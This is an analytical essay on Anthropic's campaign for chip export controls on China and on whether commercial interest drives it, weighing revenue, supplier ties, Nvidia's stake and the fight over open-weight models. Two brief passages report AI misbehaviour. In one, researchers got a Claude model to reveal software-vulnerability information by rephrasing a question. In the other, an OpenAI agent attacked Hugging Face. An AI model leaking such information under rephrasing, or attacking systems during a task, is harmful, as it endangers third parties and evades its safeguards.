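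Checking such a limit would also be difficult. Amodei compared his proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself with the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express pointed out that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where they could not detect them from a distance. Governments could count chips more easily than measure self-improvement, but Amodei concedes that companies might find ways round limits on inputs such as chips.

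### The reply from people who want a halt

Supporters of a halt think Amodei takes his first premise, that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, too lightly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause in advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. After the sequel appeared, Casar repeated that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quoted Sanders's earlier remark that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator.

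Safety researchers made more specific objections. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that Amodei's proposed waiting periods were too short and that his plan would let the industry get dangerously close to AI that builds its own successors without human involvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulators can't approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model will pose. They feared that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

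If Westover and Sheffield are right, a longer lead would help only if researchers used it to find better tests, because six more months with tests that don't work would not make a model safe.

Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason concerns China, so even a perfectly enforced agreement with Beijing would not make him support a halt.

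An American law imposing the halt would not bind Chinese developers, and given the present gap, a pause of more than about seven months could let them take the lead unless they slowed down too. A halt in the United States alone would therefore depend on chip controls even more than Amodei's slowdown does.

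## Whether the position serves Anthropic's commercial interests

Critics in the United States and China say Anthropic supports chip controls because they are good for its business, rather than out of concern about safety. The controls could weaken its Chinese competitors, leave more chips for American buyers, win it favour with security agencies and hurt Nvidia, on which Anthropic depends less than some of its rivals do. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and its figures make it possible to weigh most of these gains.

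### Cheap Chinese models

Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI models, and the filing warned investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are the cheapest alternative. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

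A lead of a few months is worth a lot to Anthropic, because more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If an equally good open model appeared within weeks of each new Claude, many customers would have little reason to pay Anthropic's prices. Export controls that delayed such models by even two or three months could protect a large part of its sales.

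Figures from Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different models, show how quickly customers can switch. Open models' share of the text processed there rose from 13 per cent in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, which suggests that developers used cheap models for bulk work and paid for Claude when a task was difficult.

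Anthropic can't easily cut its costs if prices fall. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of sales at its early 2026 pace. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so if the controls protected 1 per cent of it, they would be worth about $670 million a year.

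The protection would only be partial, however. Once a model's weights are public, an American company can run it on American chips, so the controls can affect only how good the next Chinese model is. Cheap competition also comes from American companies. OpenAI cut the price of a flagship model by 80 per cent in July, according to TechCentral.ie. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions reports that Nvidia is developing open models to compete directly with Anthropic.

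### More chips for American buyers

When chips are scarce, each one that goes to China is one that an American company can't buy. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that export restrictions have already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world, and that further changes could affect the price of computing power.

A rough calculation suggests that this gain is modest. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If all of them were H200s, they would equal less than 4 per cent of the processing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $18 billion. If keeping those chips out of China lowered those costs by 4 per cent, the company would save about $700 million a year.

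Without any controls, Chinese companies might buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, and the same calculation gives about $3.6 billion. Prices could move by more than this in a severe shortage, but long-term contracts would delay the effect on Anthropic.

The extra chips would also be available to OpenAI, Google and Meta, so Anthropic would gain little advantage over its closest competitors. Amazon and Microsoft had much the same reason to support the GAIN AI Act.

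### Suppliers who are also investors

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own software assigns each job to whichever chips offer the best performance for the price. If Nvidia raised its prices or delayed deliveries, Anthropic could move some of its work to other chips. OpenAI is more closely tied to Nvidia. According to Morningstar, Nvidia is guaranteeing large debts for OpenAI's data centres in return for chip purchases. Google designs its own chips and depends on Nvidia less than either company.

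This variety makes it easier for Anthropic to criticise Nvidia, but it still needs Nvidia's chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX's AI business. Its other large suppliers have also invested in it, as Nvidia has agreed to do:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Supplier's investments include |
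|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment rent | Up to $42 billion in notes that can convert to shares |
| SpaceX, using Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | $10 billion from Nvidia |
| Google | About $114.5 billion | About $10 billion in shares, and up to $30 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Notes that convert to 1.84 billion shares |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $1 billion at the listing |

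The SpaceX agreement makes up about 22 per cent of the total, but Anthropic will pay for it sooner than for most of the rest. Once all the capacity is ready, it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or some $37 billion a year, into 2029. The Amazon agreement, by comparison, averages $11 billion a year over ten years. Anthropic would therefore have trouble doing without Nvidia for the next few years.

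Anthropic's campaign may serve its investors Amazon and Google, which compete with Nvidia in chips. Amazon's claim alone was worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). But Nvidia chips that can't go to China are likely to go to American data centres, where they compete with Amazon's and Google's chips.

The controls Anthropic wants would also hurt AMD, another of its suppliers. In December 2025 Chhabra asked the Senate to block chips in the H200's class, whoever made them. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted that AMD was seeking permission to sell its MI325X in China at about that time. AMD later committed $2.5 billion to Anthropic's listing.

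The investors also don't always act in Anthropic's interest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. In June 2026, according to reports cited by Fortune (2026), Amazon's researchers found that they could get Claude Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon reported this to the White House, which then restricted the model. Some analysts suspected that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor, though it may have been genuinely worried.

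### Government customers

A company that treats chips as a matter of national security might appeal more to security agencies. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified government networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers.

Anthropic's position on China did not bring it lasting favour. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The following month the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In July a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, still claimed that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter".

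The designation probably did limited direct commercial damage. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it covered only the use of Claude in direct work on the department's contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. But Anthropic was willing to give up Pentagon business over the use of its models, so it was not putting favour with security agencies above everything else.

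### What the position has cost

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its terms of service, which already barred customers in China, to bar any company more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could distil Claude and use the results to compete with American technology companies.

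An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban on sales to Chinese firms would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had forgone several hundred million in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Blocks AI Access For Firms Linked To Chinese Communist Party*. Both figures come from Anthropic, and neither comes with a calculation.

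If the lost revenue was in fact $300 million, it was a substantial share, about 6.5 per cent, of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025. It is small beside Anthropic's current revenue of $67 billion a year, but the lost customers might have increased their spending too. If Chinese-owned companies had kept a 6.5 per cent share, they would now be paying Anthropic more than $4 billion a year.

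The ban may also have saved Anthropic money by making distillation harder, though it did not stop the practice. A company that wanted only to protect its models from copying would have had some reason to impose the same ban.

Anthropic also risked its relationship with Nvidia. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as part of a joint plan with Microsoft for up to $15 billion. Two months later at Davos, Amodei attacked the H200 sales. eWeek found it unusual for a chief executive to rebuke an investor and wondered whether the investment would still happen.

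In November 2026, after the dispute, Nvidia committed $10 billion to a private sale of shares alongside Anthropic's listing, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. It is unclear whether this fulfils the 2025 pledge or adds to it. At $83 a share, the money buys about 120 million non-voting shares. The dispute seems to have done little harm to Anthropic's relationship with Nvidia, which also profits when Anthropic's spending creates demand for its chips.

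The conflict with the Trump administration hurt Anthropic's business more, but chips were not the main cause. The Pentagon dispute was about how the armed forces could use Claude. The restrictions that kept two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks in June followed a disagreement over a security vulnerability. Anthropic's opposition to the H20 and H200 sales must have added to the ill feeling, but nobody has shown that it caused either penalty. These losses are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's position on chips did its business great harm.

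### Nvidia's stake

Nvidia's commercial interest in the dispute was more direct. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it earned about $17 billion in China, including Hong Kong. That was 13 per cent of its revenue, down from 17 per cent the year before. Chinese companies then ordered $16 billion worth of H20 chips. When the government restricted the chip, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, which was more than Anthropic's revenue for the year.

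The H200 offered another large market. By May 2026 the US government had licensed the sale of 880,000 chips, some of them AMD's. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would bring in $22 billion, of which the sellers would keep $16.5 billion after the government's 25 per cent share, though Beijing discouraged the purchases. A ban would cost Nvidia less than these sums if it could use the same production capacity to make chips for American customers. But it could not easily resell H20s already made for China, because few American companies would have wanted them.

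Nvidia's public positions have followed these interests closely. It spent little on lobbying until the Diffusion Rule threatened its sales worldwide. It then opposed the rule, the H20 restriction and the GAIN AI Act, each of which would have limited what it could sell. It became open to limits on exports to American adversaries only in late November 2026, when it had almost no data-centre revenue left in China. Congress was also investigating the company by then, so fear of harsher rules may explain the change just as well as the lost sales.

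A strong Chinese open-weight model that American companies run in their own data centres threatens Anthropic but creates demand for Nvidia's chips. The two companies therefore have opposing commercial interests on open models as well as on exports, and they argue opposing positions on both.

### The regulatory capture accusation

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. On 14 October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, backed the charge, claiming that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

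Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policies. Reid Hoffman, a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys", Fortune (2025) reported. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks had interests of his own, having made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies.

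Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. On the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down while "advantaging smaller competitors" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the laws Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models.

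Amodei's reply is reasonable for safety laws, because an exemption for small companies makes it harder to use a law to keep them out of the market. A start-up that grew large enough would lose the exemption, however. The reply also does not cover chip controls, which apply to Chinese developers of any size.

Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture does not fit chip controls well either. Safety laws could lead to capture by burdening American start-ups with rules that only a large company could afford to follow. Chip controls place no requirements on an American start-up that only wants to build models, and may even make its chips cheaper. A more fitting accusation would be protectionism, in which a company asks its government to hold back foreign competitors. Chinese commentators and supporters of open models came closer to making that charge.

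### The quarrel over open-weight models

Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in July 2026, which led some officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. Sacks and other critics argued that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release them. Axios wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that companies with closed models stood to benefit, and quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who feared that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

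Later that month Jensen Huang led an open letter warning Washington against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier AI developer that declined.

The letter also argued that open models improve safety by letting more people test and strengthen the systems society relies on. A case that month seemed to support this. When an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed models, but their safeguards reportedly could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then used a Chinese open model, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

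Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said a ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

He also argued that a ban would do nothing about the dangers that worried him most. An authoritarian government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, and criminals would ignore a rule written for legitimate businesses. He again called for ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, acting against smuggling and large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

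Amodei agreed with the letter that open models increase competition, but not that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The Hugging Face case does not refute his argument, since it concerned computer security, where defenders can often respond within hours.

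His denial is consistent with Anthropic's published requests. The ban he rejected would also have helped Anthropic more directly than chip controls do, because it would have immediately removed Chinese models from the American business market. A company concerned only with profit would have had good reason to support the ban, or at least to stay silent while officials considered it.

But each measure he did support would also hinder the companies behind those models. Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken future releases. Safety tests could be harder for open models to pass, because their developers can't withdraw the weights or monitor how people use them. Amodei wanted to use the test results to judge whether open models were riskier, and would exempt less capable ones. That is a fair standard if the tests are good, but Anthropic would still benefit if its cheapest serious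 competitors failed them.

### The accusation from China

In September, after Amodei's essay on slowing AI down, Chinese commentators accused Anthropic of having commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his company's advantage.

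Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, argued that people who believe AI will decide the fate of nations treat an AI company as strategic infrastructure. He said the company gains because this belief "directly increases its policy importance, raises industry barriers, and boosts its valuation". The newspaper also quoted, from the BBC, a similar complaint by the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya about concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

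The Chinese government controls the newspaper and has an obvious interest in discrediting the case for controls. But Xiao's point is consistent with Anthropic's own filing, which, according to Zhou, warns that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products. Liu's point is harder to test. Anthropic published its warnings about China six weeks before filing for its listing, but it had given similar warnings since before it had much revenue.

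### Telling the motives apart

Amodei had argued for restricting China's access to chips by October 2024, and did so again in an article published two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic's revenue for 2024 was only $386 million, and Chinese models were not yet a serious threat to it, so he can't have adopted the position in response to existing competition from them. But he might have foreseen that competition, since anyone who expects AI to become enormously valuable can also expect foreign competitors. His early support also does not show why he has kept the position now that it could be worth billions.

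The timing of Anthropic's campaign against distillation gives more reason to suspect a commercial motive than the timing of its chip campaign. The company made a law against distillation one of its main requests in May 2026, after accusing Chinese developers of copying Claude on a large scale. Such a law would directly protect its product. It could still be good policy, but by then Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to ask for it.

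Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it a noticeable share of its revenue when it was still losing billions of dollars a year. It also did not soften its stance toward Nvidia after the investment pledge. Two weeks after the announcement, Chhabra asked the Senate to block H200 sales, and Amodei's remarks at Davos were harsher than most of what he had said before. Neither decision proves that Anthropic was disinterested, because a company can accept short-term losses for a larger gain later. But together with Amodei's rejection of a ban on open models, they make it unlikely that money was the only motive.

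A comparison with Google also suggests that the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders matter. Like Anthropic, Google sells closed models and would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, and it depends less on Nvidia than Anthropic does. If commercial interest were enough to explain Anthropic's campaign, Google should have campaigned at least as hard. It has not led a comparable public campaign, and it signed Nvidia's letter on open models. The comparison is imperfect because Google has many other businesses to protect.

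If Anthropic stayed silent on safety measures that would cost it money, that could suggest a commercial motive. Controls on China's chips don't restrict Anthropic's own supply, so profit and safety conflict most clearly over how fast it should develop its own models. Amodei has called for American companies to slow down, and Anthropic delayed a major training run by at least six weeks. In its filing, the company acknowledges that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

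Anthropic was more guarded with investors than Amodei was in his essays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. In his view, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the filing warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This suggests that competition limits how much Anthropic will sacrifice for safety, but it does not show that the company's fear of Chinese AI is insincere.

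Anthropic's most suspicious omission on chips came in May 2026, six months after Nvidia pledged to invest in the company. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic called for action on distillation but did not ask the government to stop H200 sales. However, Amodei had condemned those sales in January, and in July he again called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China. If Nvidia's investment was meant to keep Anthropic quiet, it had very little effect.

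Most plausibly, Anthropic's leaders believe their case for chip controls, and the position also benefits the company. People find it easier to hold beliefs that serve their interests, so Amodei may notice evidence for the controls more readily than evidence against them, and no test of past behaviour can rule that out.

### Why the motive does not settle the argument

Both companies have made sound and unsound claims that served their interests. Anthropic stood to gain if people believed shell companies were buying chips for China, and guilty pleas later supported the substance of that claim. Nvidia stood to gain if people believed restrictions would improve Huawei's software, and Chinese developers' progress on Huawei's chips suggests that Nvidia was probably right. Nvidia also served its interests by repeatedly assuring people that there was no evidence of diversion, but those assurances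 were wrong.

Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to seek outside evidence for its claims, especially those that are hard to check. Anyone can compare the output of Huawei's factories with Nvidia's, or read a court record about smuggled servers, so it matters little which company first pointed to this evidence. The number of exchanges that Chinese developers used to distil Claude is much harder to check, because only Anthropic can see most of the traffic. Anthropic would also benefit directly from the law against distillation that it wants Congress to pass.
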